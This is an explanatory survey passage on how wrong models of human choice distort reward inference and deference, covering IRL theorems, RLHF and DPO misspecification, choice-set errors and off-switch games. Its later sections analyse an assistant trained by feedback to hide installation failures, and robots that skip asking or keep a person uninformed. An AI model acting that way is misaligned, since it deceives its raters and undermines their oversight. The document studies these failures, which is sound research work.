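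This is a mild test, though, because the robot had only one number to infer and its model was improved by mixing in the correct answer. A designer who doesn't know how people err can't do that. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues that drew on many models from behavioural psychology. In those experiments, wrong models could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and making the models less wrong could reduce those errors.

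### Which errors change the ranking of policies

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) instead ask whether the inferred reward ranks policies in the same order as the true one. They assume unlimited data, so the robot knows the person's policy exactly and infers some reward that explains it perfectly.

Suppose a robot assumes that a person is Boltzmann-rational. If she takes the best actions more often than any others, and has some chance of taking every action, the robot still infers a reward function that correctly identifies the best policies. This covers a person who slips 1 percent of the time. But the robot can rank the other policies wrongly, and it needs that ranking when the best plan is unavailable. The only error that never changes the ranking is a wrong value of β, the parameter for how reliably the person chooses better actions. A robot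 that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can't tolerate any error in that assumption.

If the robot assumes the wrong discount rate or the wrong dynamics, it may get even the best policies wrong. Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity* that, in the worst case, the inferred ranking may not be nearly right even when the assumed values are. They had previously supposed that it would be.

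Skalse and Abate needed a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Hong and colleagues use the straight-line distance between parameters, which can mislead. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without affecting any decision. Two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use the *STARC distance*, which discards differences that can't affect the ranking. It ignores bonuses that are added when the person enters a situation and subtracted when they leave it. It also ignores how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. It then rescales both reward functions to the same size and takes half the straight-line distance between them.

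The STARC distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that a robot optimising one reward loses little under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, while a large distance means it could lose a lot.

Skalse and Abate call a human model *ε-robust* to a kind of real behaviour if a robot using the model always infers a reward within a STARC distance of ε from the true one. The same bound must hold for people who fit the model, and the real behaviour must always be possible under the model. Their ε is a distance, unlike the ε of a contamination class.

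No continuous human model is robust in this sense to arbitrary small changes in behaviour, for any ε below 1. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward produce small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann model. Under the Boltzmann model, Harriet chooses the window seat 50.25 percent of the time if she prefers it by 0.01β, and 49.75 percent of the time if she prefers the aisle by the same amount. So a change of half a percentage point in her behaviour reverses the inferred preference.

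Skalse and Abate agree that this example isn't very worrying, since people rarely have such weak preferences about everything, but they prove that requiring rewards to be a certain size doesn't solve the problem. A large reward can consist almost entirely of bonuses that cancel out, leaving only a tiny remainder that affects Harriet's choices. A tighter restriction would work for the Boltzmann model. If the part of the reward that affects choices is neither very small nor very large compared with β, a small enough change in behaviour can cause only a small error. The upper limit is needed because very strong preferences are hard to tell apart, as they were when Harriet slipped.

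The result about discount rates is more surprising. Suppose Harriet can take a one-year course that costs her 8 now and brings her 10 next year. She values next year's rewards at 90 percent of this year's, so the course is worth 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1 to her. If β is 1, she takes such a course 73 percent of the time. The robot sees this and correctly concludes that the course is worth 1, but it assumes a discount rate of 91 percent. It therefore looks for a cost and a benefit that satisfy

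0.91 · benefit − cost = 1.

A cost of 181 and a benefit of 200 fit her behaviour perfectly. At her real discount rate, however, that course would be worth 180 − 181 = −1, so under the inferred reward she should skip it. If the robot had assumed 90.01 percent, it could have made the same mistake with a benefit of 20,000.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a model of human choice assumes the wrong discount rate, the reward inferred from it can be at least as far from the truth as an unrelated one. This holds for all the standard human models, in any environment where actions make a difference, however close the assumed rate is to the person's actual rate.

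They prove the same for any error in the dynamics. In their example, someone walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to take her straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One possible reward gives her 1 for any of these three moves. Another gives her −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so she behaves the same way under either. If the floor weren't slippery, she should go right under the first reward but not under the second.

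### Where the two theories part

Both sets of theorems are correct, and they differ in what they assume.

| | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that fit the behaviour best | Only one | Usually many |
| Distance between rewards | Straight line between parameters | STARC |
| Rewards the robot considers | A family that satisfies log-concavity | Nearly all |
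| Kind of guarantee | Average over possible data | Every possible true reward and every inference that fits |

The distortion depends most on how many rewards fit the human's choices. Suppose the robot already knows that the course costs Harriet 8 and must infer only the benefit. With the wrong discount rate of 91 percent, it infers 9 / 0.91 = 9.89, close to the true value of 10. Hong and colleagues' experiments likewise inferred one unknown number in an otherwise known environment. Hong and colleagues assume a unique best fit because they regard ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best fit, and that log-concavity is an opaque condition that nobody has shown to hold in typical cases.

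A prior can also rule out the extreme answers. If the robot knows neither the reward for starting the course nor the reward for finishing it, but its prior favors small rewards over large ones, it infers that Harriet gains about 0.55 from starting and 0.50 from finishing. At her real discount rate these add up to 0.995, almost exactly the right total. The split is wrong, because she dislikes the first year, but even a robot with a perfect human model couldn't learn that from choices between taking the whole course and skipping it.

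The choice of distance matters because it treats the two rewards as if the same discount rate applied to both. A robot that infers a cost of 181 and a benefit of 200, and keeps planning with its wrong rate of 91 percent, correctly recommends the course. More generally, if the robot assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational and plans in the same environment with the same wrong assumptions, its errors in inference and planning cancel, and it prefers the same plan Harriet would. The inferred reward causes problems when someone combines it with different assumptions, for example by correcting the discount rate without inferring the reward again.

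Robots infer rewards, rather than just copying people, so that they can plan in new environments. Hong and colleagues didn't try to bound the loss from acting on an inferred reward, because some new environment could always turn a small error in that reward into a large loss. Their theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will benefit people, even when all its conditions hold.

Skalse and Abate suggest a way to move from the worst case towards the typical one. Suppose the true reward has a 95 percent probability of belonging to some set of likely rewards, and the robot infers a reward from this set whenever one fits. If its human model is robust within the set, the robot infers a good enough reward with a probability of at least 95 percent. For instance, if only a single step in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount rate does not change which policies are best. However,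 someone has to choose the set, and the true reward has to be in it.

For a robot with one narrow task and a few unknown parameters, the evidence favors Hong and colleagues' optimism. An assistant that has to learn what a person cares about in general is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting. Their theorems show that a nearly correct human model isn't enough to rule out large errors there, but they don't show that such errors are common.

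### Why β matters for deferring

A wrong β is harmless both in Skalse and Abate's theorems and for Milli and colleagues' robot without a prior, because it only rescales the inferred utilities without changing their ranking. Choices alone can't distinguish a person with strong preferences who chooses noisily from one with weak preferences who chooses with little noise. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the same point about inferring a language model's preferences from its decisions.

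The decision to defer depends on β. For example, the robot whose belief about U had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20 deferred only when β was at most 20. If β is really 10 but the designer assumed 25, the robot acts without asking and gives up an expected gain of about 2.1. If β is really 25 but the designer assumed 10, the robot defers, although given its belief about U, people would be about 0.7 better off on average if it acted without asking.

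Unlimited data would not help here, because a robot that is certain of U never defers to a noisy human. Deference matters while data are still limited, when β also determines how fast the robot becomes confident. Halving the assumed β squares the factor by which each observed choice shifts the odds in favor of a good action over an equally bad one. The robot may reach the right ranking sooner, but it also stops deferring before its evidence justifies doing so.

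The error cancels in the special case where the robot's belief comes entirely from Harriet's choices. Assuming twice the real β would then double the belief's mean μ and standard deviation σ. Both sides of Agrawal and colleagues' condition, |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), would double, so the decision would stay the same. The error no longer cancels if the robot has a prior in independent units, such as money, or if interrupting her carries a fixed penalty.

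### Misspecified choice models in the training of language models

Developers of language models infer preferences from choices on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores each response. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, most developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which treats people as Boltzmann-rational, with β set to 1 and the difference in score in place of U. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses while staying close to its original behaviour.

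*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that when preferences are strong, Bradley–Terry predictions can be very sensitive to small changes in other preferences, and confirms this in trained language models. Suppose people choose response A over B 99 percent of the time, and B over C 1 percent of the time. The model then predicts that they choose A over C half the time. If they chose A over B 99.9 percent of the time instead, it would predict that they choose A over C 91 percent of the time.

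The formula itself may be wrong, meaning the function that turns a difference in reward into a choice probability, called the *link*. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested learning algorithms on control tasks where the true link was a straight line. Most of the algorithms assumed the Bradley–Terry curve, and the performance of most of them dropped significantly. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, develops methods that don't assume a particular link, only that people are more likely to choose a response the larger its advantage in reward. With enough data, these methods approach the best policy if the language model can represent it and the comparisons are varied enough. Kallus also finds that the scale of the rewards makes no difference once the developer fixes how far the model may move from its original behaviour, so a wrong β is harmless there for the same reason as in Skalse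 and Abate's theorems.

Kallus's methods still assume that everyone shares one reward function and that individual differences are random noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show what can happen if people want different things. Suppose an option gives 70 percent of people a benefit of 1 and the other 30 percent a loss of 10, for an average of −2.3. The first group chooses it 73 percent of the time and the second hardly ever, so it wins 51.2 percent of comparisons. Standard RLHF therefore gives it a slightly positive reward. If the loss were 100, the average would fall to −29.3, but the option would still win 51.2 percent of comparisons. More data would make the system more confident in the wrong answer, and so less likely to ask.

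The Bradley–Terry model goes wrong here because it gives the least weight to the people who feel most strongly. Aouad and colleagues instead fit only which option wins more often, not by how much. This gives the right ranking if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation based on real users, their method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. But it wouldn't help in the example above, where the spread is lopsided and the harmful option wins most comparisons.

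*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much this kind of error can reduce average utility. The analysis assumes that each person is Boltzmann-rational, with utilities between 0 and 1. If β is 0.2 and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best achievable average utility. The guarantee gets worse as people's choices become less noisy, because the noise reveals how strongly they feel. If someone always chooses the option she prefers, her choices don't show whether she prefers it by a little or a lot.

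For small β, standard RLHF can guarantee at most about half as much as the best method. If the language model also has to stay close to its original behaviour, the worst case for RLHF can become exponentially worse as β falls. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best guarantee. It searches for a policy whose responses win at least as often as they lose in comparisons with those of any other policy, instead of fitting a reward.

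Sometimes no reward function can describe the choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses in which people choose B over D 98 percent of the time, D over C 94 percent, and C over B 64 percent. Because these preferences form a cycle, any scores will contradict some of them. A weighted average of the pairwise preferences favors the group containing A and B, but the fitted Bradley–Terry scores favor C and D.

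Developers can also be wrong about what people are judging. They usually assume that people comparing short clips of behaviour prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible. In one example, a car in the first clip speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while a car in the second escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because the scrape incurs a penalty, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues collected real preferences in a grid world and found that the regret model predicted them better than the total-reward model did. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to policies that served people's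 interests better.

Restricting the possible rewards can be just as damaging as these wrong human models. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a popular shortcut that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO in effect considers only rewards that correspond to some setting of the language model's parameters. If the true reward isn't among them, DPO yields a substitute that depends on which pairs people compared most often.

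In Gopalan and colleagues' example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the language model has one adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the parameter, because that is the only way to reproduce people's preference for the first over the third. The model then produces the second response, which is the best, less often than before training, and its average reward falls. This happens even with unlimited data from people whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Gopalan and colleagues add variables to DPO so that it can represent more rewards. In their tests on language models, the modified method matched people's preferences better than DPO did.

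## When the model is wrong about what the human can see or choose

A robot can misread even a perfectly rational person. Her choices depend on her preferences, but also on which options she noticed and what she knew about them. If the robot is wrong about her options or her knowledge, it will draw the wrong conclusion about her preferences.

### Options the person never considered

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheap, plain pack that contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

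A person's *choice set* is the set of options she really chooses from. Freedman and colleagues sorted a robot's mistakes about this set into five classes and tested each class in simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her choice set. The robot used this route to infer how she felt about lava and about time spent on the way, then planned its own route. The table gives the average *regret*, which is the true reward the robot lost by not knowing her choice set. Negative regret means the mistake helped. "Best option" means the best one in either her real choice set or the one the robot assumed.

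| Class | Is the best option open to her? | Options the robot assumes she has | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Only some of her real ones | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All her real ones and others | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of her real ones and others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All her real ones and others | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Some of her real ones and others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the robot usually chose an equally good route anyway. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases of very high regret, the worst being 24.7.

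The robot infers the opposite of the truth when the option the person chose is the worst one on its list. This can't happen in the A classes, where she picks the best of all the options. In B2, the robot's list includes everything she rejected, so it contains something worse than her choice as long as she had at least two options. Harriet had only one, which is why the peanut robot's inference is so wrong. In B3, the options she rejected may be missing from the list. In one simulated case, the person had only two long routes through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot's list contained her route and several shorter ones with less lava, so it inferred that she wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

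Freedman and colleagues also proved that some of these mistakes cancel out on average. If the person would choose the same option from either set, swapping her real set with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. Expected regret is zero, then, if the designer is as likely to make each mistake as its reverse. That assumption seems optimistic, since a designer can easily list the products on a shelf but can't easily tell which ones a shopper overlooked.

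They suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. A2 mistakes also tended to make the robot underconfident, which gives it more reason to defer. But the choice sets in these experiments were random, and a realistic bias did more harm than most of the random ones. When the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed she had also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, regret was 0.67.

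### Why a contaminated prior does not cover this error

Suppose the robot gives even odds to two hypotheses, that Harriet prefers the flashy pack by 2β and that she prefers the plain one by 2β. If she is Boltzmann-rational and sees both packs, she buys the one she prefers 88 percent of the time. A robot that assumes she sees both is therefore 88 percent sure that she prefers the flashy pack after she buys it once, and 99.8 percent sure after she buys it three times. But Harriet noticed only the flashy pack and would have bought it whatever her preference, so the correct probability is still 50 percent.

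Contaminating the robot's prior by 10 percent gives a posterior range of 86 to 90 percent after one purchase, far from 50 percent. For the range to include 50 percent, the contamination would have to be 76 percent after one purchase and 99.5 percent after three. The prior already gave the truth a probability of one half, so the error doesn't come from the prior.

In robust Bayesian terms, the true likelihood lies outside the assumed family, which consists of Boltzmann-rational shoppers who see both packs. No value of β describes someone who always buys the flashy pack even if she would prefer the plain one. The true likelihood is not near the family either. If Harriet prefers the plain pack, the divergence between the model and her behavior is 2.1 by the measure in Hong and colleagues' bound on inferred rewards, three times what it would be if the model gave each pack an equal probability.

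Contaminating the human model, which means allowing that a share η of her choices may follow any pattern, works better, but η has to be large. The range includes 50 percent only once η reaches 43 percent, however many purchases the robot sees. A range that wide would also make it hard to learn from shoppers who did see both packs.

Adding the missing explanation to the model is more efficient. If the robot assigns a 20 percent chance to Harriet never noticing the plain pack, three flashy purchases make it 79 percent sure that she prefers the flashy one, instead of 99.8 percent. After ten, it is only 68 percent sure, because a shopper who saw both packs would probably have bought the plain one at least once. However, the designer has to think of this explanation in advance.

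### When the robot knows something the human does not

The original off-switch theorem assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) lets the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. The two still share one payoff, and the human is still rational.

In the paper's main example, Harriet wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has written code that works on only one version, and only the robot knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

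| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, Harriet should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is then 1. The two do best if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75.

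Harriet makes the best decision her information allows, but she would be wrong every time the robot asked her about legacy code. She would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails. She is always right about modern code. A single error rate of 50 percent would describe her answers overall, but the robot needs to know that all her errors are about legacy code.

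The example also shows what happens if the robot is wrong about what she can see. Suppose it assumes she can see which code it has written, but she can't. It then always asks, expecting a payoff of 2, and she gets 1. The deference guarantee holds, but she is worse off than with a robot that sometimes bypasses her. If she can see the code but the robot assumes she can't, it runs legacy code without asking, and she gets 1.75 instead of 2.

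Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the robot's observations add nothing to what Harriet already knows, even if neither of them knows everything. If her observations add nothing to what the robot knows, it never needs to ask. Between these extremes, deference does not rise steadily as she learns more or the robot learns less.

In a variant of the file example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. If Harriet knows only the first digit of the version, the robot should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If she knows the full number, the average payoff rises to 4/3, but the robot should now ask about type B and run type A without asking. When asked, Harriet would approve the code on version 1.1 and refuse it on 1.0. Those answers are right for type B, which gains 3 on 1.1 and loses 5 on 1.0, but wrong for type A, which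 loses 2 on 1.1 and gains 1 on 1.0.

Taking information away from the robot can also make it defer less. A bug-fixing assistant that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs should ask in two of the three cases, but if it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are few. In both examples, changing the available information changes which plans are possible, and the best plan may then involve less asking.

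### Requests as messages

If the robot could tell Harriet everything it had seen, it could always defer without any loss, and in the first file example she would get 2. Limited communication can instead make the robot defer less. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, describes a robot that may be in any of three situations, two of them rare. With no messages, it should always ask. If it can attach one of two messages to its request, it should use them to tell Harriet which rare situation it is in, and act without asking in the common one. The average payoff rises from 7.5 to 9.75, but the robot then asks only in the two rare situations, which can be made arbitrarily rare. With three messages, always asking is optimal again.

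With the printed payoffs, a robot that always asks could also reach 9.75 by sending the same message in the common situation and in one of the rare ones. Raising one of the payoffs by half removes this tie and preserves the conclusion.

A request itself gives the person information. If the robot asks only about modern code, Harriet can infer from being asked that the code is modern. She needs to know the robot's policy to do this, and finding the best pair of policies is computationally hard in general. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a person who ignores what a request implies. Giving such a person more information can make the outcome worse. In one example, it lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, so the robot would have a reason to keep her uninformed.

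In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) calculates the harm that can follow when a person doesn't treat a robot's request for approval as a warning. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp, worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. Only the robot can detect the damaged bracket. The operator estimates a 30 percent chance of damage, so the grasp looks worth 49 on average and she would approve it. Since asking lowers the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change her decision, the robot doesn't ask, even when it has detected the damage, and the load falls. If she knew that the robot asks only when it has detected damage, she would respond to a request by stopping the grasp.

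This failure can occur whenever the operator thinks the chance of damage is below about 34 percent. But Tong's robot can only act or ask. If it could also cancel the grasp itself, as in the original off-switch game, it would do so here unless it thought some operators would place a very high value on a grasp that brings down the shelf.

Garber and colleagues don't know how often cases like theirs arise in practice. They also point out that the shared payoff may leave out some of what people care about. If it does, a robot that bypasses a person to raise the payoff may not be serving her, even if its model of what she can see is correct.

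### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The same problem affects machines that learn from human ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because in the video it seemed to be holding the ball.

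*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Harriet, who rates its work, sees only a log. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and that to Harriet a success is worth 6, a failure with an error message −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. Installing openly is then worth 1 on average, and installing with errors hidden 0.5. An empty log could mean that the assistant attempted nothing or that it hid a failure, and Harriet thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 10 percent. An empty log therefore looks worth −0.5 to her, which makes hiding errors look worth 2.75. Training on her feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors, and would teach it to install openly only if she thought an empty log had more than an 80 percent chance of being a hidden failure.

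Too much suspicion causes a different fault. In another example, the log shows a successful installation only if the assistant produces a long, detailed version, which the person dislikes reading. If she suspects the assistant skipped the installation when the log doesn't mention it, the assistant learns to produce the long version every time.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes that people see everything, so it maximises how good the behaviour looks to them. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look best, it must have at least one of two faults. One is *deceptive inflation*, in which people overestimate its results more than they would the best policy's. The other is *overjustification*, in which people underestimate its results less than they would the best policy's, but its results are actually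 worse. The proof assumes that what people see depends only on what happened, without random noise. The result holds even with unlimited feedback from people who are Boltzmann-rational given their beliefs, so neither more data nor a better estimate of β would remove the problem.

### What a correct model of the person's view requires

The natural reply is that the designer should model what people see and believe. In the installation example, a robot that knows about Harriet's 10 percent can work out from her feedback that

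0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) + 0.9 × (value of no attempt) = −0.5.

If the AI also knows that making no attempt is worth 0, it infers that a hidden failure is worth −5 and installs openly. If it doesn't know this, other values fit her feedback just as well, such as 4 for a hidden failure and −1 for making no attempt, and these would lead it to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues give the general condition under which Harriet's feedback reveals the true values. Let G list the true value of every possible course of events. Let B be a table with a row for each thing Harriet might observe, giving the probabilities she then assigns to each course of events. Her feedback depends only on the averages B·G. It determines G, up to a constant, if and only if no reward function produces a nonzero list of values that averages to zero under every row of B. In small simulations of four cases, standard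 training never found the best policy, while a method that used the correct B found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback there left G ambiguous.

They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in B causes only a proportionally small error in G. The guarantee is therefore stable in principle, but the error in B may have to be very small. If the designer of the installation robot assumes 15 percent instead of 10, the robot infers that a hidden failure is worth −3.3, which is better than the −4 for a visible one, so it hides errors again. Any assumed figure above 12.5 percent has this effect, so an error of less than three percentage points is enough to reverse the robot's behaviour. Beliefs about things that people consider unlikely are probably also the hardest to measure.

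Nobody could write down B for a realistic task, since people don't assign probabilities to whole courses of events. Lang and Forré instead assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. The designer would still need to know which features a person cares about, how strongly each is present in every course of events, and how strongly she believes it is present given what she sees. The designer can then infer from her feedback how much she values each feature, provided her beliefs vary enough from one observation to the next.

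Lang and Forré show that the model of the human doesn't have to be exact. A richer model also works if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if feedback still determines the values without ambiguity. Making the model richer helps with the first condition but makes the second harder to meet, because the feedback has to rule out more possibilities. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this.

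There is one kind of mistaken belief that the robot doesn't need to know in advance. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers people who compare short clips of a robot's behavior and see them correctly, but may be wrong about what would happen next. Suppose Harriet wants a robot to reach a treasure on its right, and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left would bring it back on the right. She then prefers a clip in which it moves left. A robot using the regret model of Knox and colleagues would infer that she likes the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by the rewards in it plus a separate estimate of the future, which may be wrong, and learn both from her choices. They prove that this recovers her goals if a reward function can describe them and she judges every clip by the same beliefs about how the future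 unfolds, provided that in those beliefs the starting point has no lasting effect.

Real people's beliefs about a machine seem to affect their feedback. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), participants compared pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, one showing a faster drive and the other a more cautious one. Those who had first watched the car crash favored the cautious clips more than those who had watched it drive well. The difference was small but statistically significant, with 46 people in each group. Neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people the machine's current behavior before asking for their preferences. The recordings would have to be representative, since a developer could steer people's answers by choosing which ones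 to show.

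## What more evidence can and cannot repair

A robot with a wrong prior can usually correct it by gathering enough evidence from watching people and asking them questions. But more evidence often fails to correct the errors caused by a wrong human model, because the robot uses that model to interpret the evidence. If the robot has to learn people's preferences and biases from the same behaviour, it may not be able to work out what they want even with unlimited data.

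### If the human model is right

Suppose a robot starts with odds of a million to one that Harriet likes a certain kind of plan. In fact she dislikes it, and the robot correctly assumes that she gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. Each rejection divides the odds by 19. Five rejections bring the probability that she likes such plans down to 29 percent, and a sixth brings it to 2 percent. If the odds had started at a billion to one, eight rejections would have brought the probability to 6 percent. The number of answers the robot needs grows only with the logarithm of its prior odds, so even a very bad prior does little harm in the long run, unless the robot starts out completely certain, in which case no number of answers will change its estimate.

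Suppose a person's preferences are drawn from the robot's prior, her choices are independent given those preferences, and different preferences always produce different patterns of choice. Then, with probability one, the robot's posterior concentrates around her true preferences as the data accumulate. Joseph Doob proved the general result in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) fills in the proof.

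The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian's estimate tomorrow is, on average, the same as its estimate today. Estimates with this property converge as long as the quantity being estimated has a finite average under the prior. They converge to the truth because an endless record of the human's choices shows how often she makes each one, and those frequencies identify her preferences.

The theorem allows exceptions if the prior gives them a total probability of zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that such exceptions can still matter. If a prior puts all its probability on one value, the theorem holds trivially and the robot learns nothing. But if the prior gives a positive probability to each hypothesis on a list, none of them can be an exception.

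With a continuous range of preferences, the theorem may have exceptions. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) notes that the theorem doesn't identify them. Miller adds that in models with infinitely many parameters, the exceptions can form a very large set even if the prior looks sensible. A model of everything a person might care about could well have infinitely many parameters.

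For simpler models, two robots that share a correct human model but start from different priors end up with nearly the same beliefs, provided that neither prior rules out the truth. Their designers therefore have to agree on how people's preferences show in their behaviour, but not on a prior.

### If the human model is wrong

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that when no hypothesis in the model predicts the person's real behaviour, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis whose predictions come closest to that behaviour. They measure closeness with the same KL divergence that Hong and colleagues used in their bound on inferred rewards. The theorem requires the prior to put enough probability near the closest hypothesis, and it limits how complex the model may be. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior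 Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the first requirement isn't enough on its own.

Suppose Harriet likes a kind of plan, but the proposals arrive when she is busy and she rejects 60 percent of them. The robot considers only two possibilities, that she likes such plans and rejects 5 percent of them, or that she dislikes them and rejects 95 percent. Neither rate is close to 60 percent, but the divergence is 1.14 for the first and 0.56 for the second, so the robot will conclude that she dislikes them. After 60 rejections and 40 acceptances, the 20 extra rejections have divided the odds that she likes such plans by 19 twenty times. A robot that started out 90 percent sure she liked them would now put the probability at less than one in a trillion trillion.

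The record shows that both hypotheses are wrong, since a person who rejects 95 percent of proposals would almost never approve 40 out of 100. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other.

When several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not converge, as Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. If Harriet rejects exactly half the proposals, the robot's two hypotheses fit equally well in the long run, and which one is ahead depends on chance. After 10,000 answers, the gap between rejections and approvals has a standard deviation of 100, and each unit of that gap changes the odds by a factor of 19. The robot is therefore almost certain most of the time, but it alternates between certainty that she likes the plans and certainty that she doesn't.

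A wrong human model can also be harmless. If Harriet errs 20 percent of the time and the robot assumes 5 percent, the closest hypothesis is still the correct one, but the robot becomes more confident in it than the evidence justifies. The robot eventually learns Harriet's preferences as long as she answers correctly more than half the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart give a similar example from regression, in which an analyst who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors still recovers the right curve.

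More data can make an estimate more accurate, but the confidence attached to it may still be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, consider an analyst who estimates an average from noisy measurements and assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the real figure is 3, the 95 percent posterior range contains the true average only 49 percent of the time. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because the range and the typical error shrink at the same rate. If the real noise is smaller than assumed, the range is too wide.

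A robot's actions affect what evidence it gets. If it becomes confident enough to stop asking Harriet questions, it no longer receives answers that might have changed its beliefs. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies learners with wrong models who act, observe the results and update their beliefs. Their actions sometimes never converge.

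### Ten answers with one cause

It is easy to treat answers as independent when they aren't. Suppose the robot is 90 percent sure Harriet likes a plan and assumes a 5 percent error rate in her answers. If she rejects the plan ten times and the robot treats the rejections as independent, its probability that she likes the plan falls to about 1.5 in a trillion. But if she misread the price in the first message and rejected every later version for that reason, the ten rejections provide only as much evidence as one, and the correct probability is 32 percent.

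The robot can protect itself by giving some probability to a common cause. If it allows a 1 percent chance that a single judgement, right or wrong, determines all her answers, its probability that she likes the plan after ten rejections is 0.7 percent, several billion times higher than if it assumed her mistakes were independent. After a hundred rejections in a row, it rises to 23 percent. Someone who disliked the plan but made independent mistakes would have approved it about five times by then, so the unbroken run is evidence of a common cause. With more rejections, the probability approaches 32 percent, the same as after a single rejection.

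Repeated approvals are more dangerous. Suppose the plan would help Harriet as much if she likes it as it would harm her if she doesn't. When the robot is 90 percent confident that she likes it, it asks her as long as her error rate is below 10 percent. A single approval raises its confidence to 99.4 percent, and it then asks again only if her error rate is below 0.6 percent. If she approved because she misunderstood the plan, the robot stops asking before she has a chance to discover her mistake.

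### If preferences and biases are both unknown

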